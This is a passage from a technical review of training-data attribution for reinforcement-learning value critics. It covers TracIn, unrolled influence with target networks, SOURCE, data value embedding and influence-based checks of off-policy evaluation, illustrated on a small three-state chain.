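an ordinary regression with inputs $d_i$ and the observed rewards as labels. The labels are fixed, the matrix $\sum_i d_i d_i^\top$ is symmetric, and it is positive definite whenever the solution is unique. Koh and Liang's formula applies without alteration. In the chain it even gives the right answer: the fitted values are again 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and deleting the exit with reward 2 lowers $V(s_1)$ by 0.81.

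Minimising the Bellman residual can distort value estimates when a state has several successors. Suppose the data show $s_0$ leading once to $x$ and once to $y$, with no reward. The only recorded transition from $x$ ends the episode with reward 2, and the only one from $y$ ends it with reward 0. TD learning gives $V(x) = 2$, $V(y) = 0$ and $V(s_0) = 0.9$. Minimising the Bellman residual gives $V(x) \approx 1.55$, $V(y) \approx 0.45$ and the same 0.9 at $s_0$. A single prediction at $s_0$ cannot match two different targets, so minimising the residual moves the targets closer together, even though $V(x)$ and $V(y)$ then no longer match the recorded rewards.

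The attributions are distorted in the same way. Deleting the transition from $s_0$ to $y$ raises $V(x)$ from 1.55 to 2, although nothing that happens before $x$ should affect the expected reward after it. An unbiased version of the objective needs two independent next states drawn from the same state and action, so it works with a simulator but not with hospital records. The objective can also be slow to minimise. In a table with one record per state, its matrix is $(I - \gamma P)^\top(I - \gamma P)$, which squares the condition number of $I - \gamma P$. Gradient descent needs more steps when the condition number is larger. With a symmetric $P$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, squaring can raise it from about 200 to about 40,000.

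## Following influence through a critic's training run

The exact removal formula requires a linear critic at its TD fixed point. TracIn and unrolling also apply to a neural critic that never reaches a fixed point, because they follow the parameters through training. Unrolling can account for bootstrapped targets if its recursion includes them. TracIn has no term for these targets, and this omission matters even in the three-state chain.

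### TracIn on the three-state chain

In the chain $s_1 \to s_2 \to s_3 \to$ end, the discount is 0.9. The only recorded rewards are 2 and 0, from two transitions from $s_3$ to the end. Fitted evaluation starts with all values at zero. Each sweep computes targets from the previous sweep's values and sets each table entry to the average of its targets. Each of the two final transitions therefore has half the weight in the update at $s_3$.

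| After sweep | $V(s_1)$ | $V(s_2)$ | $V(s_3)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

TracIn can score any function of the parameters, and *A Snapshot of Influence* writes it in that general form. With $V(s_1)$ as the output and a rise counted as positive, the score of record $i$ is

$$\sum_{k} \eta_k\, \delta_i(\theta_k)\, \nabla V(s_i) \cdot \nabla V(s_1),$$

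where $k$ runs over the updates that used the record. In a table, the gradients of two different entries do not overlap, so the inner product is zero unless the record starts at $s_1$. Only the step from $s_1$ to $s_2$ does. Its TD error is 0 in the first two sweeps and 0.81 in the third. TracIn therefore credits all 0.81 to a record whose reward is zero, and nothing to the exits.

This is correct as an account of the updates. Garima and colleagues prove that the idealized scores of all training examples add up to the total change in the output, as they do here. The score also identifies the right record and the right moment, because $V(s_1)$ would have stayed at zero without that record in the third sweep. Someone who sees a value jump at a known point in training could use TracIn to find the batch responsible.

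The score doesn't reflect why the target was high. The target was 0.81 because $V(s_2)$ had risen to 0.9 one sweep earlier, and $V(s_2)$ had risen because the exit with reward 2 had raised $V(s_3)$ in the sweep before that. If the exit's reward had been 20, TracIn would have credited 8.1 to the same unrewarded step.

Using the loss as the output, as Garima and colleagues do, makes the problem worse for a critic. Half the squared TD error of the step from $s_1$ to $s_2$ starts at zero, jumps to 0.328 when the targets start using the new value of $s_2$, and returns to zero in the third sweep. The idealized score counts the fall of 0.328 but not the rise, because no training step caused the rise. The scores therefore do not add up to the change in the loss over training, which is zero.

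TracIn scores can also keep growing after the values have stopped changing. From the second sweep on, the two exits have TD errors of $+1$ and $-1$, so their updates raise and lower $V(s_3)$ by 0.5 and cancel. Their scores for $V(s_3)$ are 2 and $-1$ after three sweeps, and 51 and $-50$ after 101. The same happens in supervised learning when two identical inputs have different labels. It is very common in critics, because a random environment gives one state many different targets.

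The checkpoint version evaluates each gradient at the first checkpoint saved after the example's use. Garima and colleagues assume that training visits every example exactly once between checkpoints, but random draws from a replay buffer do not satisfy this assumption. The scores also depend on which copy of the critic supplies the targets. Suppose the chain's program saves a checkpoint after every sweep and computes TD errors from the old values that the sweep used as targets. The update has then already moved the value of $s_1$ to its target, so the step from $s_1$ to $s_2$ has a TD error of zero at every checkpoint and gets no credit. If each checkpoint's own values supply the targets instead, the error at the second checkpoint is 0.81 and the step gets credit.

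Garima and colleagues found that checkpoints from periods of fast loss reduction were more informative than evenly spaced ones. A critic's loss can rise while its value estimates for earlier states are still adjusting to later rewards, so changes in the value estimate being traced are probably a better guide than loss to which checkpoints to keep.

### Carrying reward shares through the updates

For a table, the missing information is easy to keep. The TD update is a weighted average,

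$$V(s) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,V(s) + \eta\,[\,r_j + \gamma V(s')\,],$$

and is linear in the rewards and the current values. Lim and Lee (2023), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning with Experience Replay*, write the replay version as an average of such updates over a batch, which is linear too. One can therefore store a vector $m(s)$ beside each value, with one weight for every recorded reward, and update it in the same way:

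$$m(s) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,m(s) + \eta\,[\,e_j + \gamma\, m(s')\,].$$

Here $e_j$ has a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. If the values start at zero, $V(s) = \sum_j m_j(s)\,r_j$ holds after every update, and $m_j(s)\,r_j$ is the contribution of reward $r_j$ to $V(s)$.

In the chain, the first sweep gives each exit a weight of 0.5 at $s_3$. The second sweep multiplies these weights by 0.9 and passes them back to $s_2$, giving each exit 0.45. The third does the same for $s_1$, giving each exit 0.405. The exit with reward 2 therefore contributes 0.81 to $V(s_1)$, and the other exit contributes nothing. The two earlier steps have weights of 1 and 0.9 but also contribute nothing, because their rewards are zero. Perturbing each reward gives the same weights at the fixed point.

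A linear critic with fixed features needs a matrix $M$ with one row per parameter and one column per recorded reward. With $d_i = \phi_i - \gamma\phi_i'$ as before, an update on record $i$ is

$$M \leftarrow M + \eta\,\phi_i\,(e_i^\top - d_i^\top M).$$

At the TD fixed point, column $j$ of $M$ equals $A^{-1}\phi_j$. Before training reaches that point, $M$ still gives the exact shares for the current critic, but the fixed-point formula does not.

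The matrix must keep columns for records that have left the buffer. A replay buffer usually drops its oldest transition when a new one arrives, but the dropped reward is still part of the values it helped to form. Later updates can carry it to states that training had not reached while the record was in the buffer.

The initial values also influence the estimates. Suppose every state's value in the chain starts at 10. After two sweeps $V(s_1)$ is 8.1, all of it from the starting value of $s_3$. One sweep later $V(s_1)$ is 0.81, and none of it comes from the initial values. Their influence lasts longer in a task that never ends, because each sweep multiplies their total weight by $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, 37 percent of that weight remains after 100 sweeps. Lim and Lee's algorithm allows starting values of up to $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $R_{\max}$ bounds the size of a reward. For rewards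 of at most 1 that limit is 100, so initial values at the limit could still add about 37 to an estimate after 100 sweeps.

States absent from the data are the extreme case. *GTRL* (2026), which studies a critic for pairs of states and goals, proves that a table entry that the training data cannot reach keeps its initial value permanently.

Storage limits the method, since a million transitions and 1,000 features need a billion weights. Finding the share of a value that comes from one group of rewards, such as all those for docking at a charger, takes less storage. A second run uses the same sampling order but sets the initial values and all rewards outside the group to zero. The resulting value is the group's share.

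A backward pass gives all the weights for a single query state $s$. It starts with $p = \phi(s)$ and goes through the updates from last to first. At an update on record $i$, it adds $\eta\,\phi_i^\top p$ to the weight of $r_i$ and then replaces $p$ with $p - \eta\,(\phi_i^\top p)\,d_i$. When the pass reaches the start of training, the inner product of $p$ with the initial parameters is their contribution to the value estimate. The pass needs the sampling order and the learning rates, but no checkpoints, because it doesn't use the critic's values.

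In Q-learning, one can pass back the weights of whichever action had the highest value. The shares then add up correctly, but they do not show why that action had the highest value, and a small change in a reward could have made another action's value higher.

A neural critic has no fixed features, so its values are not linear in the rewards. A rough version of the bookkeeping still works for small learning rates. Let $\kappa_k(s, s_i) = \nabla V(s)\cdot\nabla V(s_i)$ be the gradient overlap at step $k$. An update on record $i$ changes $V(s)$ by about $\eta\,\delta_i\,\kappa_k(s,s_i)$, so the weights change by

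$$\eta\,\kappa_k(s,s_i)\,[\,e_i + \gamma\,\bar m(s_i') - m(s_i)\,],$$

where $\bar m$ holds the weights for the target network's values. This combines TracIn's account of the update with an account of the target. It is expensive because every update can move every state's value, and it takes the overlaps as given, although the data shaped those as well.

### A recursion for a neural critic with a target network

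In the unrolled recursion for a critic, both the critic and its delayed copy carry a disturbance. Let their parameters be $\theta_k$ and $\bar\theta_k$. A batch of $B$ transitions produces the updates

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \frac{\eta}{B}\sum_i \delta_i\,\nabla V_{\theta_k}(s_i), \qquad \bar\theta_{k+1} = (1-\tau)\,\bar\theta_k + \tau\,\theta_{k+1},$$

with $\delta_i = r_i + \gamma V_{\bar\theta_k}(s_i') - V_{\theta_k}(s_i)$. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a scheme of this kind with $\tau = 0.02$, so the copy lags about 50 updates behind the critic on average.

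As in supervised unrolling, $u_k = d\theta_k/d\epsilon$ is the disturbance to the critic when record $j$ loses weight. The copy has its own disturbance, $\bar u_k = d\bar\theta_k/d\epsilon$, and both start at zero. Differentiating the two updates gives

$$u_{k+1} = (I - \eta H_k)\,u_k + \eta\gamma\, C_k\,\bar u_k - \frac{\eta\, n_k}{B}\,\delta_j \nabla V_{\theta_k}(s_j),$$

$$\bar u_{k+1} = (1-\tau)\,\bar u_k + \tau\, u_{k+1},$$

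where $n_k$ is the number of times the record appears in the batch and

$$H_k = \frac{1}{B}\sum_i \big[\nabla V_{\theta_k}(s_i)\nabla V_{\theta_k}(s_i)^\top - \delta_i \nabla^2 V_{\theta_k}(s_i)\big], \qquad C_k = \frac{1}{B}\sum_i \nabla V_{\theta_k}(s_i)\,\nabla V_{\bar\theta_k}(s_i')^\top.$$

The matrix $H_k$ is the Hessian of an ordinary regression onto fixed targets. Bootstrapping enters only through $C_k$, which converts a change in the copy's value at the next state into a change in the critic at the current state. Removing the record changes $V(s)$ by an estimated $\nabla V_{\theta_T}(s)^\top u_T$.

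In the chain, where the copy takes the critic's values after each sweep, the exit with reward 2 disturbs $V(s_3)$ by $-1$ in the first sweep. The disturbance reaches $s_2$ as $-0.9$ in the second sweep and $s_1$ as $-0.81$ in the third. Dropping the $C_k$ term leaves supervised unrolling with frozen targets, in which the disturbance stays at $s_3$.

In *Correcting Momentum in Temporal Difference Learning*, Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2021) derived the corresponding matrix for a critic without a target network, where $\bar u_k = u_k$ and the two matrices combine into $H_k - \gamma C_k$. They too stress that this matrix is not the Hessian of the loss. They aimed to correct an optimizer and did not apply the matrix to data attribution.

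The target network delays influence. If training copies the critic outright into the target network every 10,000 updates, then, leaving aside generalization between states, a change at one state can move back only one step per copy. A reward 20 steps away therefore needs 20 copies, or about 200,000 updates, to reach an estimate. This delay matters when only part of training is unrolled, a common shortcut. Bae and colleagues note that earlier work on large models unrolled only the last pass through the data. If the unrolled stretch of a critic's training contains no copy, $\bar u_k$ is zero throughout and the result is frozen-target attribution, even if the code includes $C_k$.

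Running the recursion requires the critic and its copy at every step, the contents of every batch and the learning rates. For a critic with a million parameters and a million updates, the critic's parameters alone take up 4 terabytes in 32-bit numbers. Saving every thousandth step and recomputing the steps in between reduces this to about 8 gigabytes. This adds roughly the computation of one more training run, and it works only if the program reproduces the original arithmetic exactly.

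Each step requires one product with $H_k$ and one with $C_k$, both of which can be computed without forming the full matrix. Computing $C_k\bar u_k$ takes a directional derivative of the copy at the next states, then a backward pass through the critic at the current states. Working backwards from one value estimate requires only a single pair of vectors for all records, whereas working forwards requires a separate pair of disturbances for each record.

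For most deep critics, the recursion needs more terms. If the optimizer uses momentum, the recursion must also track disturbances to its running averages of past gradients. If the agent is also learning to act, the recursion needs a disturbance term for the policy's parameters, to account for the target changes that *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* measures.

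A narrow search for papers from 2025 and 2026 found none that applies TracIn or unrolling to a deep critic with bootstrapped targets. *RL-IF* comes closest, but its recursion is for a policy's parameters. Support for the critic recursion therefore comes from derivation, and the most closely related measurements come from research on optimization.

### How much TD updates overlap

TracIn misses some influence in the chain because the gradients at different states do not overlap. A neural network shares its parameters between states, so an update at $s_3$ could raise $V(s_1)$ directly, and TracIn would then give it some credit, depending on how much the gradients overlap.

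Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, measured this overlap under the name of interference. For two transitions $x$ and $y$, the inner product of the loss gradients is

$$\delta_x\,\delta_y\,\nabla V(x)\cdot\nabla V(y),$$

which, apart from the learning rate, is one term of a TracIn score with the loss as output. A positive value means that an update on $x$ also reduces the loss on $y$.

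On three Atari games, researchers updated a network on one recorded state and measured how the TD loss changed at states up to 30 steps before and after it. When the network learned from fixed targets, such as observed returns or the outputs of an already trained critic, the loss also fell at neighbouring states, especially within about ten steps. With Q-learning targets, the effect was less than a tenth as large and faded faster with distance, and with two of the optimizers the loss at neighbouring states rose slightly. Mixing longer observed returns into the targets made the gradients of neighbouring states more alike.

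They trace part of the problem to the signs of the TD errors. Suppose there are no rewards, the discount is 1, and six successive states have predicted values 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2. The TD errors alternate between $+1$ and $-1$. If the network treats the states as nearly identical, an update that corrects one prediction pushes half of the others the wrong way. For predictions of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, every error is $+1$, so one update pushes every prediction the right way. On the game MsPacman, networks with more gradient overlap tended to have more sign changes between neighbouring states, with a correlation of 0.71.

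These results suggest that TracIn on a deep Q-learning critic would often behave as it does on a tabular one, giving most of the credit to updates on very similar states and little to distant rewards. The evidence is indirect, since the Atari experiment measured changes in loss. These can be small even when the gradients $\nabla V$ overlap a lot, because TD errors differ in sign. When TracIn's output is a value, it does not include $\delta_y$, so its scores could be larger. A direct test would measure $\nabla V(x)\cdot\nabla V(y)$ between a query state and the states where the rewards occurred.

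Bengio and colleagues also related the overlap to generalization. They trained agents to uncover an image piece by piece and classify it, and compared them with ordinary classifiers of the same architecture. Among classifiers, networks with more overlap between examples had a larger gap between training and test performance, with correlations above 0.9. Among value-based agents, more overlap tended to go with a smaller gap once there was enough data, which fits a critic that memorizes states separately. But the correlation across all runs was weak, ordinary regression showed a similar pattern, and the size of the training set explained most of the gap in every case.

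Later work moved away from gradient products. *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measures the change in squared TD error after an update, which the gradient product approximates to first order. The direct measure also takes less compute, since it needs only a forward pass for each transition, and training methods that reduced it were more effective against interference than one that optimized gradient alignment. The same substitution would work for attribution over a few updates, by applying each update and recording how far the value of interest moved.

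The 2021 paper on momentum tests something closer to unrolling. Momentum reuses old gradients, which are out of date because the parameters have changed since they were computed. In TD learning the target has changed too, so Bengio and colleagues call these gradients doubly stale. They corrected the old gradients with a linear approximation based on the matrix described above, without its second-derivative part. The correction had no clear benefit in supervised tasks, but it significantly lowered the error of a critic evaluating a fixed policy on Mountain Car, a small control problem.

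With narrow, local features, an update at one state hardly moved the targets of other states, and the correction made no difference. As the researchers widened the features so that they overlapped more, the targets drifted more and the correction helped more. In a critic with overlapping features, the coupling term should likewise matter across many pairs of states at once, whereas in a table each record couples only two entries.

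They also compared the corrected gradients with gradients recomputed at the current parameters. On Mountain Car, the cosine similarity was close to 1 for most of training and fell as the critic converged. In experiments where the agent was also learning to act, it was only about 0.1. This is a reason for caution about unrolling, but it doesn't test unrolling directly. The correction had to hold over the whole distance the parameters moved during a window of updates. Unrolling recomputes its derivatives at each step and needs linearity only over the gap between the runs with and without a record. The omitted second derivatives and the cruder matrix required for the largest networks may also explain part of the drop.

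### Adapting SOURCE to a critic

Long runs have too many steps to store, so Bae and colleagues' method, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments. Within a segment of $K$ steps, it treats the average Hessian $\bar H$ and an example's average gradient as constant. By the end of the segment, a disturbance present at the start has been multiplied by $\exp(-\eta K \bar H)$. This factor is close to zero in directions of high curvature, so training erases disturbances in those directions and retains the others.

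For a critic whose copy changes only at intervals, the adaptation is fairly simple. Between copies the targets are fixed and the critic is doing ordinary regression, so SOURCE's formula applies with one extra term. Over $K$ steps on $N$ records,

$$u_{\text{end}} = e^{-\eta K\bar H}\,u_{\text{start}} + \big(I - e^{-\eta K\bar H}\big)\,\bar H^{-1}\Big(\gamma\,\bar C\,\bar u - \tfrac{1}{N}\,\overline{\delta_j\nabla V(s_j)}\Big),$$

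where $\bar C$ is the average coupling matrix and the bar over the last term marks an average over the segment. At each copy, $\bar u$ takes the value of $u$. If every segment is long enough for the exponential to vanish, a linear critic's disturbances build up the series for $A^{-1}$ one term per copy.

The segments must then end where the copies happen. With a copy every 10,000 updates, a million updates give 100 segments, while Bae and colleagues used three in their main experiments. Merging segments would save compute but lose links between states. For example, in the chain, the first sweep's disturbance of $-1$ at $s_3$ is gone from that state by the second sweep but reaches $s_1$ in the third.

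A slowly averaged copy has no such breaks. One has to exponentiate a larger matrix that acts on both disturbances together,

$$\exp\!\left(K\begin{pmatrix} -\eta\bar H & \eta\gamma\bar C\\ \tau I & -\tau I\end{pmatrix}\right),$$

and this matrix is not symmetric. SOURCE relies on a symmetric approximation of the Hessian, because it can then apply the exponential to each eigenvalue separately. That fails even for the chain with no target network, whose matrix $I - \gamma P$ has a single eigenvalue, 1, and only one independent eigenvector. Methods that compute the effect of a matrix exponential on a vector without an eigendecomposition would still work, at the cost of more matrix products.

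SOURCE's assumption that each example appears in a batch $B/N$ times on average throughout training also needs to change. A transition cannot be sampled from a replay buffer before the agent records it or after the buffer drops it, and its chance of selection falls as the buffer grows. Using a separate average for each segment could account for this. SOURCE also treats the Hessians and gradients of different steps as independent. Bae and colleagues acknowledge that successive parameters are correlated, and a target copy that stays the same for thousands of steps adds to the correlation.

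SOURCE's results in supervised learning give some reason to try it on a critic. When training stopped after three epochs, SOURCE best predicted the effects of removing training examples, followed by TracIn and then influence functions. SOURCE also did well when a model trained on one dataset and then another, which resembles a critic whose targets change from stage to stage. However, every method's predictions correlated much less with the actual effects when only one example was removed, so even a good approximation may be unreliable for single transitions.

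### Influence that depends on when a record is used

Repeated uses of the same transition from a replay buffer have different effects. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* defines the influence of one use as the change in the final model when an example is removed from a single training step and everything else is kept. For the chain, the table shows the critic's final values when the exit with reward 2 is missing from one sweep.

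| Sweep without the exit | $V(s_1)$ | $V(s_2)$ | $V(s_3)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| first | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| second | 0.81 | 0.45 | 1 |
| third | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The early use determines the value of the distant state, and the late use determines the value of the nearby one. In language-model training, the paper found that influence was high for a short opening phase, then low for a long stretch, and rose gradually towards the end. Influence in a critic need not follow a single curve like this, because the pattern depends on how far the queried state is from the reward.

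The paper's method, data value embedding, stores a vector for each use of a training example. The inner product of this vector with a query's gradient gives the influence of that use on the query. The method computes the vectors backwards from the last training step, using the overlap between each example and those that came later. Later examples that resemble an earlier one reduce its influence, since they would have taught the model the same thing.

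For a critic without a target network, the corresponding vector for record $j$ at step $k$ is

$$E_k(j) = \eta_k\Big[\nabla V_{\theta_k}(s_j) - \sum_{t>k}\sum_{i\in B_t}\big(\nabla V_{\theta_t}(s_i) - \gamma\nabla V_{\theta_t}(s_i')\big)^{\!\top}\nabla V_{\theta_k}(s_j)\;E_t(i)\Big],$$

with sums instead of averages over batches and without second derivatives. The estimated effect on $V(s)$ of removing that use is $-\delta_j\,\nabla V_{\theta_T}(s)^\top E_k(j)$. A later record that starts in a state like $s_j$ still reduces the earlier record's influence. But a later record that leads into such a state has the opposite sign, and it carries the influence back to its own starting state. A target network requires a second set of vectors for the copy.

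The original method also approximates curvature with products of loss gradients, which suits the cross-entropy loss of language models. For a squared TD error, this would multiply the curvature by $\delta_i^2$, so a perfectly predicted transition would appear to have no effect on earlier disturbances, when it actually both damps them and passes them on. The formula above avoids this problem by using products of value gradients.

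Data value embedding is fast in its original setting, language models. For a model with 410 million parameters, it computed and stored vectors for about 668 examples per second, compared with 42 for an efficient influence-function implementation. Both needed about 170 gigabytes of disk space. The method achieved this by using random projection to compress the vectors to 1,024 dimensions. Replay requires more storage because the total grows with the number of times examples are used. A million updates with batches of 256 would need about a terabyte for the gradients at the starting states and another terabyte for those at the next states. The method also assumes plain stochastic gradient descent as a stand-in for Adam, the adaptive optimizer common in deep reinforcement learning.

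## Exact influence calculations in off-policy evaluation

Influence is easier to calculate in off-policy evaluation than in a deep critic's training run because the dataset is complete before evaluation starts, the evaluated policy doesn't change, and the value estimate has a closed form for simple function classes. One can therefore calculate the effect of deleting a record without following any training steps. Gottesman and colleagues derived these calculations for FQE with nearest-neighbour averages or a linear critic, and for five importance-sampling estimators. They then used the nearest-neighbour version to choose which hospital records a doctor should check.

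### Influence and the 5 percent threshold

Let $\hat v$ be the estimated value of the evaluation policy and $\hat v_{-j}$ the estimate after deleting transition $j$. The total influence is

$$I_j = \hat v_{-j} - \hat v,$$

and the individual influence on the value of a recorded state-action pair is

$$I_{i,j} = \hat q_{-j}(s_i,a_i) - \hat q(s_i,a_i).$$

The total influence averages $I_{i,j}$ over only the starting transitions whose recorded action matches the evaluation policy's choice, so patients who first received a different treatment are not used as starting points. If doctors gave the recommended first treatment mostly to patients with milder illness, the estimate mostly describes those patients.

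Gottesman and colleagues divide the absolute total influence by the absolute value of the estimate, $|I_j|/|\hat v|$, and flag a transition when the ratio exceeds 0.05. This ratio depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. In the three-state chain, deleting the exit with reward 2 gives a ratio of 100 percent for the value of $s_1$. Adding 5 to both exit rewards raises that value to 4.86, but the deletion still changes it by 0.81, so the ratio falls to 17 percent.

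If no transition crosses the threshold, the estimate appears stable, although Gottesman and colleagues stress that it could fail in many other ways. If some do, experts judge whether the recorded action would typically lead from the recorded state to the recorded next state. The evaluator can have some confidence in the estimate if the experts accept every flagged transition. If they reject one, the evaluator can declare the estimate unreliable, re-evaluate without that transition, or limit the claim to starting states whose estimates do not depend on it.

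### Nearest-neighbour evaluation

Nearest-neighbour FQE estimates the value of a state-action pair by averaging over recorded transitions that started nearby. Gottesman and colleagues set the distance between different actions to infinity, so transitions with different actions are never neighbours. Every transition that starts within a radius $R$ is a neighbour and has equal weight.

The calculation needs two values for each record $i$. One is $\hat q_i$, the value of the recorded pair $(s_i,a_i)$. The other is $\hat q'_i$, the value of the next pair, $(s'_i, \pi_e(s'_i))$, which combines the next state with the evaluation policy's action there. Let $N_i$ and $N'_i$ be the numbers of neighbours of these two pairs. Two matrices store the neighbours:

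$$M_{ij} = \frac{1}{N_i} \text{ if record } j \text{ starts near } (s_i,a_i), \qquad M'_{ij} = \frac{1}{N'_i} \text{ if record } j \text{ starts near } (s'_i,\pi_e(s'_i)),$$

with zeros everywhere else. Multiplying a list of numbers, one per record, by $M$ averages them over the neighbours of each recorded pair. Multiplying by $M'$ does the same for the next pairs. One round of FQE is then

$$\hat q' \leftarrow M'(r + \gamma \hat q').$$

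Starting from zero and substituting repeatedly gives

$$\hat q = M(r+\gamma\hat q') = M\,(I + \gamma M' + \gamma^2 M'^2 + \dots)\,r = \Phi\, r.$$

The entry $\Phi_{ij}$ is the weight of reward $r_j$ in the value of pair $i$, so $\Phi_{ij}r_j$ is a reward share. Each factor of $M'$ accounts for one further step ahead and is multiplied by one factor of $\gamma$.

In the chain, let record 1 be the step from $s_1$ to $s_2$, record 2 the step from $s_2$ to $s_3$, and records 3 and 4 the exits with rewards 2 and 0. Each state is its own neighbourhood. The first row of $M'$ has a 1 in column 2, the second row has 0.5 in columns 3 and 4, and the last two rows are empty because records 3 and 4 end the episode. The first row of $\Phi$ is $(1,\ 0.9,\ 0.405,\ 0.405)$. Multiplying this row by the rewards gives 0.81.

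Gottesman and colleagues treat the sum as complete when FQE runs for more rounds than the longest trajectory has steps. This holds if each path through the data stays within one trajectory. But neighbours also connect different patients, so a path can go from late in one patient's stay to early in another's, and it can be longer than any recorded trajectory. With a discount below 1, the missing terms shrink as FQE runs for more rounds. With $\gamma = 1$, as in the intensive-care study, they shrink only as paths end, so the number of rounds could affect the estimate.

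### Two routes from a deletion to a value

Write $y_j = r_j + \gamma\hat q'_j$ for record $j$'s target. If $j$ is a neighbour of the pair $(s_i,a_i)$, the value $\hat q_i$ is an average of $N_i$ targets, one of which is $y_j$. Taking one number out of an average changes it by

$$\frac{\hat q_i - y_j}{N_i - 1}.$$

This is the direct route. The deletion also changes the value that follows every record $k$ whose next pair has $j$ as a neighbour:

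$$\Delta_k = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\hat q'_k - y_j}{N'_k - 1} & \text{if } N'_k > 1,\\[2mm] -\hat q'_k & \text{if } j \text{ was the only neighbour.}\end{cases}$$

A change of $\Delta_k$ in the value after record $k$ has the same effect as a change of $\gamma\Delta_k$ in its reward, and $\Phi_{ik}$ converts a change in that reward into a change in $\hat q_i$. Adding both routes gives

$$I_{i,j} = \mathbb{1}[j \text{ near } i]\;\frac{\hat q_i - y_j}{N_i-1} \;+\; \gamma\sum_k \Phi_{ik}\,\Delta_k.$$

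Suppose we delete the exit with reward 2 and look at the value of $s_1$. The direct route contributes nothing, because the exit does not start at $s_1$. Record 2 leads into $s_3$, where the average falls from 1 to 0, so $\Delta_2 = -1$. With $\Phi_{12} = 0.9$, the influence is $0.9 \times 0.9 \times (-1) = -0.81$, which is correct. The paper's printed formula lacks the minus sign in the case of an only neighbour, so a program that used it would give those effects the wrong sign.

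A more serious limit is that the formula uses the $\Phi$ of the full dataset, but a deletion also changes $\Phi$. Gottesman and colleagues describe the formula as exact, and it is if a path can pass through the deleted record's neighbourhood only once. For an example where a path can return, suppose that $\gamma = 0.5$ and the data hold three records: $A$ to $B$ with reward 0, $A$ to $A$ with reward 1, and $B$ to $A$ with reward 0. The value of $A$ is 0.8. Deleting the first record raises it by 1.2, to 2, but the formula gives an increase of 0.96. Computing $\Phi$ without the deleted record corrects the error, but requires solving a sparse system of equations for each deletion.

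The published version needs much less computation. FQE takes time proportional to $N^2T$ for $N$ records and $T$ rounds, because each row of $M'$ has few nonzero entries. Influence analysis then takes time proportional to $N$ times the number of starting pairs.

A record has a large influence when its target differs from its neighbours' targets, when it has few neighbours, and when the evaluation policy's path from the starting states passes through it. Gottesman and colleagues illustrated the last two conditions with an agent that moves across a plane towards a rewarded region. They made the data sparse in two regions and repeated the experiment with 200 new datasets. Influences were much higher in the sparse region on the way to the reward than in a region with dense data. They were extremely low in the other sparse region because the transitions there did not lead to any reward.

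### Dead ends

A transition is a dead end if no record near its next state has the action the evaluation policy would take there. When a dead end is influential, Gottesman and colleagues conclude that the policy cannot be evaluated from these data, without needing an expert to review the transition. Experts can still use the dead end to see which data are missing.

A dead end is an empty row of $M'$, so the estimated value beyond it is zero. The real end of an episode also has an empty row, so a program has to mark the two differently. If rewards are positive, the zero at a dead end is too low and makes the policy look worse than it probably is. In the intensive-care study no reward is above 0, so a dead end gets the highest possible value, and a policy can look good because the data run out.

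There is no such warning with a linear or neural critic, because it has no neighbourhoods that could be empty and extrapolates a value for any state and action. Deleting a record changes the critic's parameters, which changes its estimates everywhere. Gottesman and colleagues therefore limit the dead-end check to nonparametric estimators.

### Sequences of influential transitions

When a path runs through a sparsely recorded region, each step may have only one supporting record. Suppose such a path earns nothing until a reward $R$ arrives $n$ steps after the start. The value at step $k$ is $\gamma^{n-k}R$, which is discounted by $\gamma^k$ at the starting state. Deleting the only record at step $k$ sets that value to zero and lowers the starting value by $\gamma^k \times \gamma^{n-k}R = \gamma^n R$. This is the same for every $k$, so either all the records in the sequence cross the threshold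 or none do. If the path also earns rewards along the way, deleting an early record lowers the starting value more than deleting a later one, because it cuts off more of those rewards.

Gottesman and colleagues propose showing the expert one transition from the sequence, which reduces the work of review. If the expert rejects that transition, the whole sequence loses its support and the other transitions no longer matter. If the expert accepts it, any error elsewhere in the sequence remains unseen, since the other transitions may be less plausible even though they have equal influence.

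Deleting one record at a time can also miss a fault that many records share. Suppose 50 records start in one neighbourhood, and a faulty device gave 20 of them a reward of 1 when all 50 should have 0. The estimate is 0.4. Deleting all 20 faulty records lowers it to zero, but deleting only one lowers it by about 3 percent, which is below the threshold, so the estimate would count as stable in an influence analysis.

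### Linear critics and whole trajectories

For a linear critic, the weights are $w = A^{-1}b$ as before, except that $\phi_j$ now describes the recorded pair $(s_j,a_j)$ and $\phi'_j$ the next pair $(s'_j,\pi_e(s'_j))$. Gottesman and colleagues correct the inverse of $A$ in two updates, each with the Sherman–Morrison formula, which avoids a fresh inversion:

$$B_j = A^{-1} + \frac{A^{-1}\phi_j\phi_j^\top A^{-1}}{1 - \phi_j^\top A^{-1}\phi_j}, \qquad A_{-j}^{-1} = B_j - \frac{\gamma\, B_j\phi_j\phi_j'^\top B_j}{1 + \gamma\,\phi_j'^\top B_j\phi_j}.$$

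The new weights are $w_{-j} = A_{-j}^{-1}(b - r_j\phi_j)$, and the individual influence is $I_{i,j} = \phi_i^\top(w_{-j} - w)$. The published version defines the next-state features with the discount included, then multiplies by the discount again. Here $\phi'_j$ doesn't include the discount, so $\gamma$ appears only once.

The first of the two updates can fail even when the remaining records fully determine the value. This happens with a single state that has one feature equal to 1, $\gamma = 0.9$, and ten records that each lead back to that state. Here $A = 10 \times 0.1 = 1$, so the first denominator is $1 - 1 = 0$ and $B_j$ does not exist. The one-step removal formula still works because its denominator is 0.9.

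Gottesman and colleagues estimate that calculating influence takes $D^3$ operations per record for $D$ features, or $ND^3$ for the whole dataset, compared with $ND^2$ for the evaluation itself. That is more than necessary, because each update needs only matrix-vector products and one outer product, which take $D^2$ operations per record. With 1,000 features, this reduces the computation roughly a thousandfold.

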